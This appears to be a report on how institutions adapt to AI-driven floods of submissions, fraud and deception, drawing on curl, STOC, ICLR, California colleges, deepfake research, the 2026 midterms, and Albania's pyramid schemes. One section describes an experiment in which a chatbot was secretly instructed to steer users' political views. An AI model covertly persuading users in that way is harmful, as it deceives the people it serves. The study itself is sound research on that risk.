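Many institutions depend on reading what strangers send them. Maintainers of open-source software have to read security reports, colleges consider every application, and scientific conferences consider every paper. One worthless submission wastes only a few minutes or hours of somebody's time. But with language models, writing a submission takes far less effort than reading one, so an institution can receive more than its staff can read even if no single submission does much harm.

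### Why delays grow before the limit

In the simplest model from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, an office can handle an average of *m* submissions a day and receives an average of *r*. As long as *r* is below *m*, a submission spends an average of 1/(*m* − *r*) days in the office, counting both waiting and reading. For an office that never closes and can handle 100 a day, the formula gives these results:

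| Arrivals per day | Average time in the office | Average number in the office |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1.2 hours | 4 |
| 90 | 2.4 hours | 9 |
| 95 | 4.8 hours | 19 |
| 99 | 24 hours | 99 |
| 100 | No limit | No limit |

Going from 80 arrivals to 95 makes the time four times as long, even though the office still has capacity to spare. This happens because submissions arrive irregularly. A line builds up in a busy hour, and the staff cannot use the time they spent idle earlier to clear it. At exactly 100 arrivals the backlog grows without limit, though slowly at first, reaching a little over 200 on average after a year. This threshold effect gives some warning, because delays lengthen before the office reaches its limit.

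In the model, submissions arrive at random at a steady average rate, reading times vary randomly, the staff work as a single reader in order of arrival, and nobody gives up waiting. The assumption about reading times matters little. If every submission took exactly the same time to read, going from 80 to 95 would multiply the delay by 3.5 instead of 4. The assumptions about staff matter more, since real staff work late, hire help or read less carefully.

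AI can also reduce *m*. A long and plausible submission takes longer to reject than an obviously bad one, so the same staff process fewer submissions. If capacity falls from 100 to 85 while arrivals stay at 80, the delay is the same as with 95 arrivals and a capacity of 100.

Triage, or sorting submissions before reading them properly, can help a great deal. If 60 of the 95 are junk that a reader can recognise in a tenth of the usual time, the day's work shrinks to the equivalent of 41 full readings. But triage by reputation only shifts the delay from known senders to strangers. If 40 of the 95 come from people the staff already know, and the staff interrupt other work to read those, the known senders wait an average of 24 minutes and the strangers wait eight hours. The average over everyone is still 4.8 hours.

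### Good reports after bad ones

curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet. It is part of so many phones, cars and televisions that its developers put the number of installations at perhaps 30 billion. In 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws. By the time the scheme ended it had produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and cost just over $100,000, according to curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg.

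Most of the vulnerability reports sent to curl had always been wrong. Of the first 477, about 65% described neither a vulnerability nor any other bug, but the security team could usually dismiss the bad ones in a few minutes. AI made the bad reports longer and more convincing. In 2025 the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell from over 15% to under 5%. Stenberg wrote that summer that each report occupied three or four people for between half an hour and three hours each. At that rate, finding one real vulnerability takes 10 to 80 hours of combined work when 15% of reports are right, and 30 to 240 hours when 5% are. Some of the team's seven members had perhaps three hours a week for curl.

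The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to submit "made up lies". Money cannot have been the only attraction, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid and saw no meaningful increase.

The junk did stop. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) reported in April that the confirmed share was back to 15% or 16%, but that reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025. By late May there was more than one a day. Twice as many reports with three times the success rate means about six times as many real vulnerabilities. Each vulnerability needs a repair and a public advisory, while a false report needs only a rejection, so the team had more work than during the flood of junk. Ending the payments may have driven away the worst reporters, but AI models were improving at the same time, and the two effects cannot be separated using curl's figures.

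Reporters who invented a flaw to collect a reward were committing a small fraud. Many others seem to have been careless, since Stenberg thought they sincerely believed what a chatbot had told them. By the spring of 2026, most reporters were using AI well and finding real problems. All of them drew on the same few people's time, and the legitimate reporters put the greatest strain on it. This makes it hard to count curl as a victim of mass misuse, especially since the reports also made the program safer for its users.

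In July the team accepted no vulnerability reports. The maintainers felt immediate relief, as Stenberg wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), and paying customers kept their support. Only seven reports arrived in the first week after reopening, one of them a real vulnerability, according to Stenberg's weekly update for 8 August 2026. The queueing model would have predicted a rush, but some reporters had apparently lost interest in finding vulnerabilities or not looked for any.

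The project may also have been lucky with its timing. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic reported one of curl's worst flaws in years, one that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. If the report had come at the start of July, it would have waited a month.

Since 26 October, people who find minor flaws in curl have had to report them in public, where outsiders can help with the work. "We must act to survive," Stenberg wrote. He acknowledged that attackers will have slightly longer to exploit those flaws before users get the fixes.

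curl has *adapted*. The team still repairs flaws and ships new versions, but honest researchers have lost their rewards and users have lost some protection. The margin is thin, because much of the adaptation consists of people working longer. In May, Stenberg described working more than ever before, on top of his usual 50-hour weeks, and worrying about his colleagues. Companies that depend on curl could pay for more developers, but the July closure did not bring in a single new support contract.

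### Twice as many papers by the same deadline

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. For 2027, the organisers thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules. They introduced the rules, and STOC's public list still shows 1,665 submissions.

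When a conference has a fixed timetable, extra papers reduce the attention each one gets rather than creating a growing queue. Authors had to submit by 2 November 2026 and will get decisions on 1 February 2027. The programme committee has 99 members. If three members read each paper, each member would have about 50 to read in three months, compared with 24 if there were 800 submissions. In practice outside reviewers take a share, but they are busy too.

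None of this requires fraud. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes authors who use AI to solve an important open problem without understanding the problem or why anybody cares about it. Such a paper may be correct but make a poor conference talk, because its author cannot answer questions. Other authors understand their results and have become more productive. The committee cannot distinguish the two groups by the number of papers.

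Under the new rules, nobody may be an author on more than five submissions. Papers are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it. The videos are a sensible test of understanding, but watching all 1,665 would take 555 to 833 hours, so reviewers will probably watch them only in doubtful cases.

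STOC has *adapted* so far, but in ways that burden authors. The grade is provisional because the committee's main job is to choose good papers, and nobody can judge its choices before February.

### Students who do not exist

Fake enrolment is plain fraud. A criminal uses a stolen or invented identity to enrol in an online class, usually at a community college, and hands in enough work to stay on the register until the financial aid arrives. A chatbot can do the homework for hundreds of these fake students at once.

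California's community colleges are a likely target because they accept almost everyone. In 2024 they recorded 1.2 million fraudulent applications, about 31% of the total, and 223,000 suspected fake enrolments. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that thieves had taken at least $11.1 million in aid that the colleges could not recover. That is about $50 for each suspected fake enrolment and well under 1% of the aid their students receive.

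The lost class places probably matter more than the money. Voice of San Diego described a professor at Southwestern College who began a term with 104 people in her online classes and on the waiting lists, and had 15 left after two weeks of checking. A real student who found those classes full might have had to wait a term for a course needed to graduate. Identity theft victims can also end up with loans they never took out.

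AI is only part of the explanation. The fraud surged in 2021, after the pandemic had moved classes online but before ChatGPT existed. State officials already suspected then that about a fifth of applications were fake. The increase to nearly a third could reflect better AI, more stolen identities or better detection.

The college system has adapted. It still teaches about two million real students, and nearly all the aid goes to them. But it has failed some students, who cannot get into classes because fake students have filled them.

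### Who pays for the defences

A cap on submissions per author often achieves little because it restrains only a few prolific people, not the thousands who send one paper each. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, now allows 20 papers per author, a number that fewer than 0.2% of authors exceeded the year before. It still received about 60,000 submissions for 2027, three times as many as for 2026.

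ICLR's stricter rule limits each author to one paper on which no author is qualified to review. About 20% of the 2026 submissions were of this kind, and they need reviews but supply no reviewers. If every paper needs three reviews, each paper in the other 80% has to contribute an average of 3.75 reviews from its authors. Papers without a qualified reviewer among their authors that reached full review succeeded about half as often as papers by members of the programme committee, though ICLR calls many of them excellent. The rule therefore mainly affects newcomers, including good ones. ICLR admits that it may also tempt them to add an established researcher who did none of the work as an author.

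Public names discourage people with a reputation to protect, but do much less to deter someone using a throwaway account. The curl project found that reporters it had banned could register again. At a conference, showing reviewers the names can also hurt unknown authors. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin found that reviewers who could see names at the 2017 computing conference WSDM were more favourable to papers from famous authors and top universities than reviewers who could not.

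An application fee could deter fraud, but genuine applicants would have to pay it too. California lost about $9 per fraudulent college application in 2024, so a $10 fee would exceed the average amount stolen per application. About 2.6 million applications were genuine, and those applicants would pay $26 million, more than twice what the thieves stole. The colleges could spend that money on students, but they would lose some applicants who could not spare $10. Waivers for poor applicants would solve that problem but would also let thieves avoid the fee. In May 2025 the college system's governing board decided to tighten identity checks and explore a fee.

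curl considered a fee too. A deposit that reporters get back if they are right would suit a project that pays rewards. Someone with a 1% chance at $500 would not risk $10 on it, while a researcher with an even chance would. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments and refunds would create more work, and because a fee might put off people with real findings. Without rewards, it would mostly deter people who were trying to help.

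Identity checks are better aimed at fraud, because real students can pass them and invented ones should not. In June 2025 the US Department of Education told colleges to check about 125,000 first-time aid applicants that summer, in person or on a live video call. At ten minutes each, the checks would take about 21,000 hours of staff time and the same amount of students' time. The hardest cases are people without a current identity document, such as some homeless students. Identity checks would not help STOC or curl, because their troublesome senders are mostly real people.

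AI screening saves reading only if it is accurate. ICLR (2026) used an automated check for references to papers that did not exist, a common mistake of language models. The check often flagged real references, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people reviewed every flagged paper, and authors could appeal. Suppose 2% of 20,000 papers contain an invented reference, and a screen catches them all but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 400 papers correctly and 980 wrongly, and without human review, honest authors would suffer for those errors.

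### Can institutions adapt fast enough?

The usual reply to worries about floods of submissions is that institutions adjust. Governments and companies cannot keep capable AI away from everyone forever, so society has to get better at living with it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking as given what it can do and who has it. They describe three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or less rewarding, as ending curl's rewards did. Defence stops such use from succeeding, for example by catching a fake student before the aid goes out. Remedy limits the damage afterwards, for example by cancelling a loan in a stolen name.

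curl and STOC support the reply. curl changed its rules several times in ten months, and STOC rewrote its own between one edition and the next. Others are following. Three theorists were surveying colleagues in December 2026 on how FOCS, the field's other leading conference, should change, according to the introduction to Braverman (2026), *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*.

The colleges were much slower, with four years passing between the surge in fake applications and the federal identity checks. A small team can close its inbox for a month, but a public college exists to admit people and has to follow state and federal rules. The colleges' experience illustrates Bernardi and colleagues' observation that some adaptation happens spontaneously but that it usually benefits from deliberate planning.

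An institution also has to work fast enough to keep up with growth in submissions. An office working at half its capacity will reach its limit in about 16 months if submissions double every year and its capacity grows by 20% a year. A new rule that cuts submissions in half would delay this by 16 months. Caps, fees and checks of this kind each provide a one-time reduction, so an institution that relies on them has to keep finding new ones. The alternative is to make reading a submission take as little effort as writing one.

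Feige (2026), in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, expects AI to improve both the speed and the quality of reviewing. Two Harvard professors concluded that AI reviews of articles are now better than the best human ones by every measure, as Jones reported in *AI Article Review “Better Than Humans at Their Best”* (2026). They had little reason to want this result, since one of them had set out to prove the value of human reviewers and the finding threatens their own peer-review service.

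curl's experience is more mixed. In May 2026 a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, and after hours of checking, the team agreed with one. AI reviewers do catch mistakes that curl's human reviewers miss, but Stenberg still considers the human reviews much better overall. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

Low-effort screening works best where a machine can test the answer. Proposed changes to curl's code never overwhelmed its maintainers, because about 200 automated jobs test each change before anyone has to look at it. A proof checker could do something similar for many of STOC's papers by establishing that their theorems are true, but the committee would still have to decide which of the 1,665 papers deserved a place on the programme.

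## Covert persuasion and deepfakes: does repeated deception wear down trust?

A voter who sees a video of a candidate usually has no quick way to check it, whereas a software project can test a proposed change automatically. Deception might therefore do damage that a backlog does not, because people who have been fooled often enough could stop believing true things as well. This is how trust breaks down in the 2040 story.

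Discussions of this danger often treat three different outcomes as one. Deception can change people's opinions, of a policy for example. It can give them false beliefs, such as that a politician announced a tax he never mentioned. It can also cause general distrust, so that people doubt genuine news and recordings. Each outcome needs separate evidence, because a chatbot could change millions of opinions using only true statements.

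### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

The best evidence on slow, hidden persuasion comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot service similar to ChatGPT and invited nearly five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks.

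In the stealth group, 1,422 people used a chatbot with a secret instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone. The chatbot was to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. A control group of 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

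The stealth chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also estimated that, in a hypothetical vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, eight weeks of covert argument would shift the vote by 1 percentage point and one open conversation would shift it by 21.

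The 1-point figure has a 95% range of −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect on the vote could be zero or nearly 4 points. The estimate on the five-point scale is more precise, but its range still begins very close to zero. For the open conversation, the range is 17 to 25 points.

One reason for the small effect is that basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations. After five weeks, just a third of the group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers gave all three groups an economic news story and suggested topics to discuss. Even then, 40% of the stealth group never encountered the subject. There were a little over two such conversations per person on average, each with about 54 words on basic income. That is roughly 120 words in eight weeks, compared with 212 in the one open conversation.

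The number of words does not fully explain the difference, since more than half as many words had only a tenth of the effect. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings heard 2.4 times as many arguments as those whose conversations had offered the fewest, but they did not change their minds any more than that group did. A passing remark in a conversation about household bills may be much less convincing than a sustained argument.

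One of the experiment's two models was DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight model, so almost anyone could run a similar chatbot. Finding people to talk to it would be harder. Fewer than one in a thousand of the invited voters enrolled, even though the researchers paid participants.

Velez and colleagues tested one chatbot on one issue. Outside an experiment, someone might get the same message from a chatbot, a video and a dozen fake accounts, and find it convincing because the sources seem independent. Eight weeks is also too short to measure the effects of years of exposure. The researchers measured trust in the chatbot, but not in news or institutions. Trust in the chatbot did not fall, though the stealth group was slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

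### AI against champion debaters

The 21-point result fits other evidence that AI is very persuasive once a conversation begins. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for cash prizes. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 percentage points, and AI moved it 4.6 points further.

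AI also raised more real money than professional fundraisers did. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to a fundraiser raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to AI raised it by about 21p.

AI's main advantage seems to be speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, it only matched debaters who had trained against it. The advantage therefore depends on people reading long messages, and the conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Few users targeted by covert persuasion would spend anywhere near that long on a subject they had not raised.

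Political conversations with chatbots are also rare. In the last week of September 2026, shortly before the midterms, roughly 0.5% of Americans' conversations with Claude were about elections and voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

### Would the small shifts add up?

If the effects didn't fade, a covert chatbot that shifted opinion by 1 point every eight weeks would shift it by about 32 points over five years, more than the open conversation did. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

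If that fading was steady, people lost about 30% of the remaining effect every eight weeks. The damage-and-repair model from the 2040 story then applies. With 1 point added and 30% lost in each period, the shift levels off at 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3 points. With 3.7 points added, the top of the experiment's range, it would level off at about 12 points.

The conclusion changes if each shift fades only partly. If 15% of each shift were permanent, five years of 1-point shifts would leave a permanent change of about 5 points, and the total would keep rising. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks after the first, which might have helped show how the effect fades, but they cancelled it because the effect was so small. Their weekly surveys during the experiment gave no clear sign that the effect was growing.

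A 1-point shift could decide a close election, so covert persuasion might matter even if its effects don't accumulate. But a rival campaign could push in the opposite direction, which would cancel out some of the effects.

### What people come to believe

Persuasion can leave people with false beliefs because people are bad at noticing false claims. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied or made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were wrong (a correlation of 0.05). Wrong claims were associated with changes of opinion about as strongly as accurate ones. But AI can also correct false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI substantially reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

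Many political fakes are small individually. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) describes a series of AI impersonations of Prime Minister Keir Starmer announcing fees for using toilets, taxes on Christmas decorations and a ban on carrying hot drinks in public. The fakes followed nearly the same template, which suggests an organised campaign or people copying one another. The study could not establish how many viewers believed them or changed their attitudes as a result.

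An earlier experiment suggests that a fake more often leaves people unsure than convinced. In *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020), Vaccari and Chadwick showed about 2,000 British adults versions of a fake video in which Barack Obama insults Donald Trump. About 16% believed that Obama had said it, while a third were unsure. People who were unsure also reported less trust in news on social media. But Vaccari and Chadwick randomized only which video people saw, so part of this link may exist because people who were already distrustful were more likely to feel unsure. The study also predates today's much better fakes.

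### Doubting what is true

Liars can exploit that uncertainty. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit a guilty person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) gives the example of a military commander who is shown a video of himself giving an unlawful order and says that somebody cloned his voice. The claim can help him even if the judges eventually reject it, because prosecutors may have to spend months proving that the video is genuine.

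In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested whether politicians gain support by falsely calling real scandals misinformation, using five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals, and some then read an invented statement in which the politician denied the story this way. The false denial raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, but mostly failed when the evidence was a video. Reading the denial did not reduce general trust in the media. The researchers ran these experiments before convincing AI video was common, so video may now offer less protection against a false denial.

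A case from Sudan shows that people judge a denial by more than how the recording looks or sounds. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) studied the replies to a man named Ardol, who had tweeted that a recording was AI-generated. Most people rejected his claim, often because the recording contained inside jokes and local slang that they thought AI could not produce. One told him he was not important enough for anyone to fake. As AI improves, jokes and slang will become weaker evidence that a recording is real, but people will still be able to ask who had a reason to fake it.

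Warnings about fakes can also lower belief in real material. *Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two experiments in which people who had read about deepfakes were no better at spotting manipulated videos, but were more likely to think that any video was fake, including real ones. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar side effect among 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones.

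How much this matters depends on how common fakes are. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 political videos are fake, and a warning makes viewers reject an extra 10% of everything they see. They will reject 2 more fakes and 98 more genuine videos. If half the videos were fake, they would reject 50 more of each. A blanket warning therefore does the most damage when fakes are rare. More specific advice may avoid the problem. In an experiment with 3,919 Americans, Altay, De Angelis and Hoes (2024) found that tips on recognising *reliable* news increased belief in true stories and trust in traditional media.

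The closest test of whether the effects of deception accumulate is *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (2024), by Altay, Lyons and Modirrousta-Galian. They showed 2,735 Americans sets of headlines in which the share of false ones ranged from 17% to 83%. People who saw a higher share of false headlines trusted the news less afterwards. But they did not rate individual headlines as less accurate, and they were just as good at telling true from false.

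So repeated falsehood can lower trust, at least for a few minutes. The result also shows why survey answers about "the news" may predict behaviour poorly, since people who say they distrust the news may still believe a particular true report. None of these experiments followed people through months of deception, so the effect on trust could fade as quickly as the effect on opinions, or it could build up.

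### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The American midterm elections of November 2026 exposed far more people to AI-made political material than any experiment could. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. This spending was still a small part of campaign advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university research group that tracks political ads, reports in *2026 Elections* (2026) that ad spending on Senate races alone reached $463 million in the two weeks to 11 October, a rate at which $187 million would last less than six days.

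By 11 October, the Wesleyan researchers had found 220 video ads made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose this (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). The group had found only 33 such ads in May, according to its September release, *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026).

The true share of undisclosed ads may be higher still. The Wesleyan Media Project's researchers looked for AI disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for signs of AI in the pictures, so they could easily have missed an ad with no disclaimer and no visible flaws. They describe their total as an undercount.

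Undisclosed AI use is not always deceptive. Some campaigns used AI to replace stock footage, such as a picture of a handshake. Others used it to show opponents saying things they never said. In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of the Democrat James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue about God and gender.

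Talarico won. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reports that Republicans suffered heavy losses nationwide and that their strategists think campaigns are still learning to use AI. These results are evidence against the idea that fakes can easily decide elections, but they cannot show that the ads had no effect. Talarico might have won by more without the ads. A 1-point effect would be impossible to detect in an election result, because the economy, the candidates and ordinary advertising also change votes.

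Campaigns may also have spent money on a less persuasive use of AI by making videos instead of using chatbots. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. However, a campaign can pay to show voters a video but cannot make them spend 15 minutes arguing with a chatbot.

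The effect on trust is even less certain. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to say, "I'm not going to believe anything." That is only a prediction, but the experiments on warnings suggest that people who expect fakes will also doubt some genuine videos. Voters may also distrust the campaigns themselves. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes growing evidence that such ads may backfire, and notes that Americans don't trust AI.

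### Why falling trust is not evidence about AI

The share of American adults who told Gallup they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media fell from 72% in 1976 to 28% in 2025. Of that 44-point fall, 38 points came before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Trust fell steeply over the next three years, by 6 points, but it had fallen faster between 2018 and 2022, from 45% to 34%.

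Elsewhere, trust in news has held steady on average. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, which surveys more than 40 countries, put it at 40% in 2023, 2024 and 2025. AI tools spread rapidly in those years, so if they were destroying trust everywhere, the average should have fallen, unless something else was raising it.

Trust in elections depends heavily on who wins. The Pew Research Center found that 59% of American voters thought officials had run the 2020 election well, and 88% thought the same of the 2024 election. Among Donald Trump's voters, the figure rose from 21% after he lost to 93% after he won. Deepfakes became much easier to make between those elections, but the totals can't show how deepfakes affected trust, because the winner changed too.

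Researchers cannot tell from a trend alone whether it was caused by AI, politicians' attacks on the press, partisan media or a change of government. AI also reached almost everyone at about the same time, so there is no similar country without it to compare against. A better study would randomly vary how much AI-made material people saw over several months, then measure their trust in news and their belief in particular true reports. Researchers could do this by adding a few questions to an experiment like that of Velez and colleagues.

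### Adapted so far

American elections have adapted and still decide who holds office, but candidates have to spend time denying things they never said, and voters have to work harder to find out what is real. By June 2026, more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media that apply to political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. Most of these laws require a label.

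The adaptation is weak in places. OPB (2026), Oregon's public broadcaster, reported that state officials were investigating whether Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican candidate for Congress, had broken a disclosure law with a series of AI videos. By then he had lost his primary. A fine after the election would not undo the result if a candidate won with the help of an undisclosed fake.

The grade applies to elections, not to public trust, and nobody has isolated AI's effect on trust. An election would fail at a core function if so many people rejected genuine evidence of the count that officials could no longer establish who won. After the 2020 election, most of the losing candidate's voters did not believe officials had run it well, but the winner still took office because courts and election officials relied on paper ballots, recounts and sworn testimony. Fake videos do not alter those records,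 so an election can survive a good deal of public distrust as long as the people who certify the result still accept the records.

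## Albania and the Mekong scam centres: fraud large enough to change a state

American institutions have mostly kept working despite a lot of fraud and fakes, but fraud has changed governments elsewhere. In 1997, the Albanian government lost control of much of the country and fell after a group of investment frauds collapsed. Along the Mekong river in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, scams against foreigners have made criminal groups rich enough to win protection from officials and, in places, control of territory. Albania's collapse had nothing to do with AI, so it is evidence about how much fraud a state can withstand, whatever tools the fraudsters use.

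### How half of Albania came to invest

A pyramid scheme pays its early investors with money from later ones. It owes more than it has from the first day, but it looks sound as long as new deposits cover the payments. Payments that arrive on time attract more investors.

*The Rise and Fall of the Pyramid Schemes in Albania* (Jarvis 2000), by an economist at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), is the main account of the Albanian schemes. The first of the companies behind them appeared in 1991–92, as communism ended. Some had real businesses. VEFA, the largest, owned supermarkets, a bitumen mine and a cruise ship. Many Albanians believed the companies also made money by smuggling goods into Yugoslavia, which was under United Nations sanctions. The companies paid depositors 4–5% a month until the end of 1995.

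The UN suspended the sanctions in December 1995, which ended the smuggling. The companies then raised their rates to 6% a month in January 1996 and 8% around the time of the May election. At 8% a month, a debt doubles in nine months. New schemes with no real business offered even higher rates. By November one of them, Xhafferi, was promising to triple deposits in three months. It owed about $297 million when it collapsed. At the promised rate, that debt would have grown to about $890 million after three months and $2.7 billion after six, as much as Albania produced in all of 1996.

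People sold their homes and farmers sold their animals to invest. One resident said that Tirana, the capital, smelled and sounded like a slaughterhouse that autumn.

Jarvis lists 1.69 million depositors, or 51% of the population. A shorter article, *The Rise and Fall of Albania's Pyramid Schemes* (Jarvis 2000), puts the share at about two-thirds, mainly because it lists more depositors for the two most popular schemes. Both figures could include people twice if they had money in two schemes, so "about half" is the safer description.

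Most depositors had little at stake. Xhafferi and a similar scheme, Populli, had nearly 90% of the depositors and owed them about $240 each. VEFA and another large company, Gjallica, had a tenth of the depositors but owed two-thirds of the money. They owed an average of about $6,900 per depositor, in a country where annual income per head was about $745.

In November 1996 the schemes' debts had a face value of $1.2 billion, or 45% of that year's national output. A later table, based on auditors' reports, gives a total of $1.7 billion, or 64%. Part of this debt was interest that had been promised but never paid, which made up about $200 million of the roughly $450 million that VEFA owed.

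### One small default

On 19 November 1996 a scheme called Sude stopped paying. It accounted for only 2% of all the schemes' debts, about $38 million, and fewer than 1% of their depositors. But its failure made people doubt the other companies too, and new deposits dried up. VEFA and three others tried to look more prudent by cutting their interest rates to 5% a month, but this didn't work.

In January 1997 Sude and Gjallica declared bankruptcy, and riots broke out, especially in the southern city of Vlore, Gjallica's home. The government froze $250 million that Xhafferi and Populli held in banks, about half of what they owed, and later returned it to depositors. It left the largest companies alone, and VEFA was still advertising on television during the worst of the violence.

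By March most of the army and police had deserted, and the government had lost control of the south, where people had invested most. It resigned on 8 March. Looters took almost a million weapons from armouries, and rioters burned tax offices and customs posts. About 2,000 people died.

An all-party government took over and asked for foreign help. An Italian-led force arrived in April, and voters elected a new government in June. National output fell by 7% in 1997 and grew by 8% in 1998, but depositors got back very little beyond the money in the frozen accounts. The government refused to compensate them from taxes. Jarvis calls that refusal courageous and says it made the economy much easier to stabilise.

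The debt built up over about five years, although much of it came at the end. Gjallica took in more than 80% of its deposits in 1996. The failure of one minor company, Sude, was enough to set off the collapse, whereas the 2040 story needed a simultaneous attack on three continents' power grids. The collapse was large because of the accumulated debt, and since every large scheme was insolvent by then, some other default would have set it off within months if Sude had not failed.

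The schemes also hid the harm as it grew. Albanians thought they were getting richer, so hardly anyone demanded protection until it was too late to provide it.

### Weak banks and friendly politicians

Fraud on this scale needed help from the country's institutions. Albania's state banks took five or six days to move money between their own branches, and bad loans had forced the central bank to limit their lending. Many businesses therefore borrowed from informal lenders, who were useful and mostly honest. From outside, the pyramid companies looked much like these lenders, and for years even the IMF did not distinguish between them.

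Politicians protected the companies. Several of the largest donated to the ruling Democratic Party's election campaign. When a new law seemed to let the central bank close the companies, the chief prosecutor decided that the law did not apply. From September 1995 the central bank's governor was almost alone in urging action. In November 1996, as the schemes began to fail, the prime minister accepted a medal in honour of VEFA's fifth anniversary.

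The government's authority was also weak before anyone lost money, because many people believed it had rigged the May election. Before the collapse, *The Economist* warned that depositors "may not take it quietly", according to *Tirana Times*.

These causes matter because the lost savings did surprisingly little economic damage by themselves. Jarvis found that the schemes mainly moved wealth from many people to a few thousand, and that the disorder afterwards did the most damage. A government that people trusted, and that had not taken the companies' money, might have survived the same losses. Nobody can test this, because no other country has had schemes so large relative to its economy. Russia's MMM and Romania's Caritas collapsed in the 1990s without bringing down the state, but they were smaller relative to those countries' economies.

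On the scale of absorbed, adapted and failed, the Albanian state *failed*. For several months in 1997 it could not police the country, collect taxes or control its territory. It had recovered most of those functions by the end of the year.

The case supports the weak claim that accumulated small harms can make an institution fail, but it differs in one important way from the fraud future at the start of this report. There were many victims, and most of their losses were small, but the authorities eventually put only 17 companies into administration. Thousands of unconnected fraudsters would not all have run out of money in the same winter.

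### Victims abroad, power at home

Most victims of the Mekong scam centres live abroad, so they cannot riot against the host government. The proceeds arrive in places where officials earn little.

Scam centres, or compounds, are guarded offices and dormitories where staff defraud people online, often with fake romances and investments. Some staff are willing, but traffickers have lured many others with false job offers and hold them by force. UNICRI (2026) cites an estimate of at least 300,000 workers. When the pandemic emptied the region's casinos, operators turned many into scam centres, according to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP).

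The money has bought protection in different ways. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2024) described criminal influence over casino compounds, special economic zones and border areas. Crisis Group's *Transnational Crime and Geopolitical Contestation along the Mekong* (2023) traced fifteen years of growth in casinos, scams and other illicit business in Laos and Myanmar, around a stretch of the river that includes the Golden Triangle economic zone. AsiaNews (2026) reported that a scam centre had been found less than 800 metres from a drug laboratory in Myanmar's Shan State, in an area where it is unclear who is in charge.

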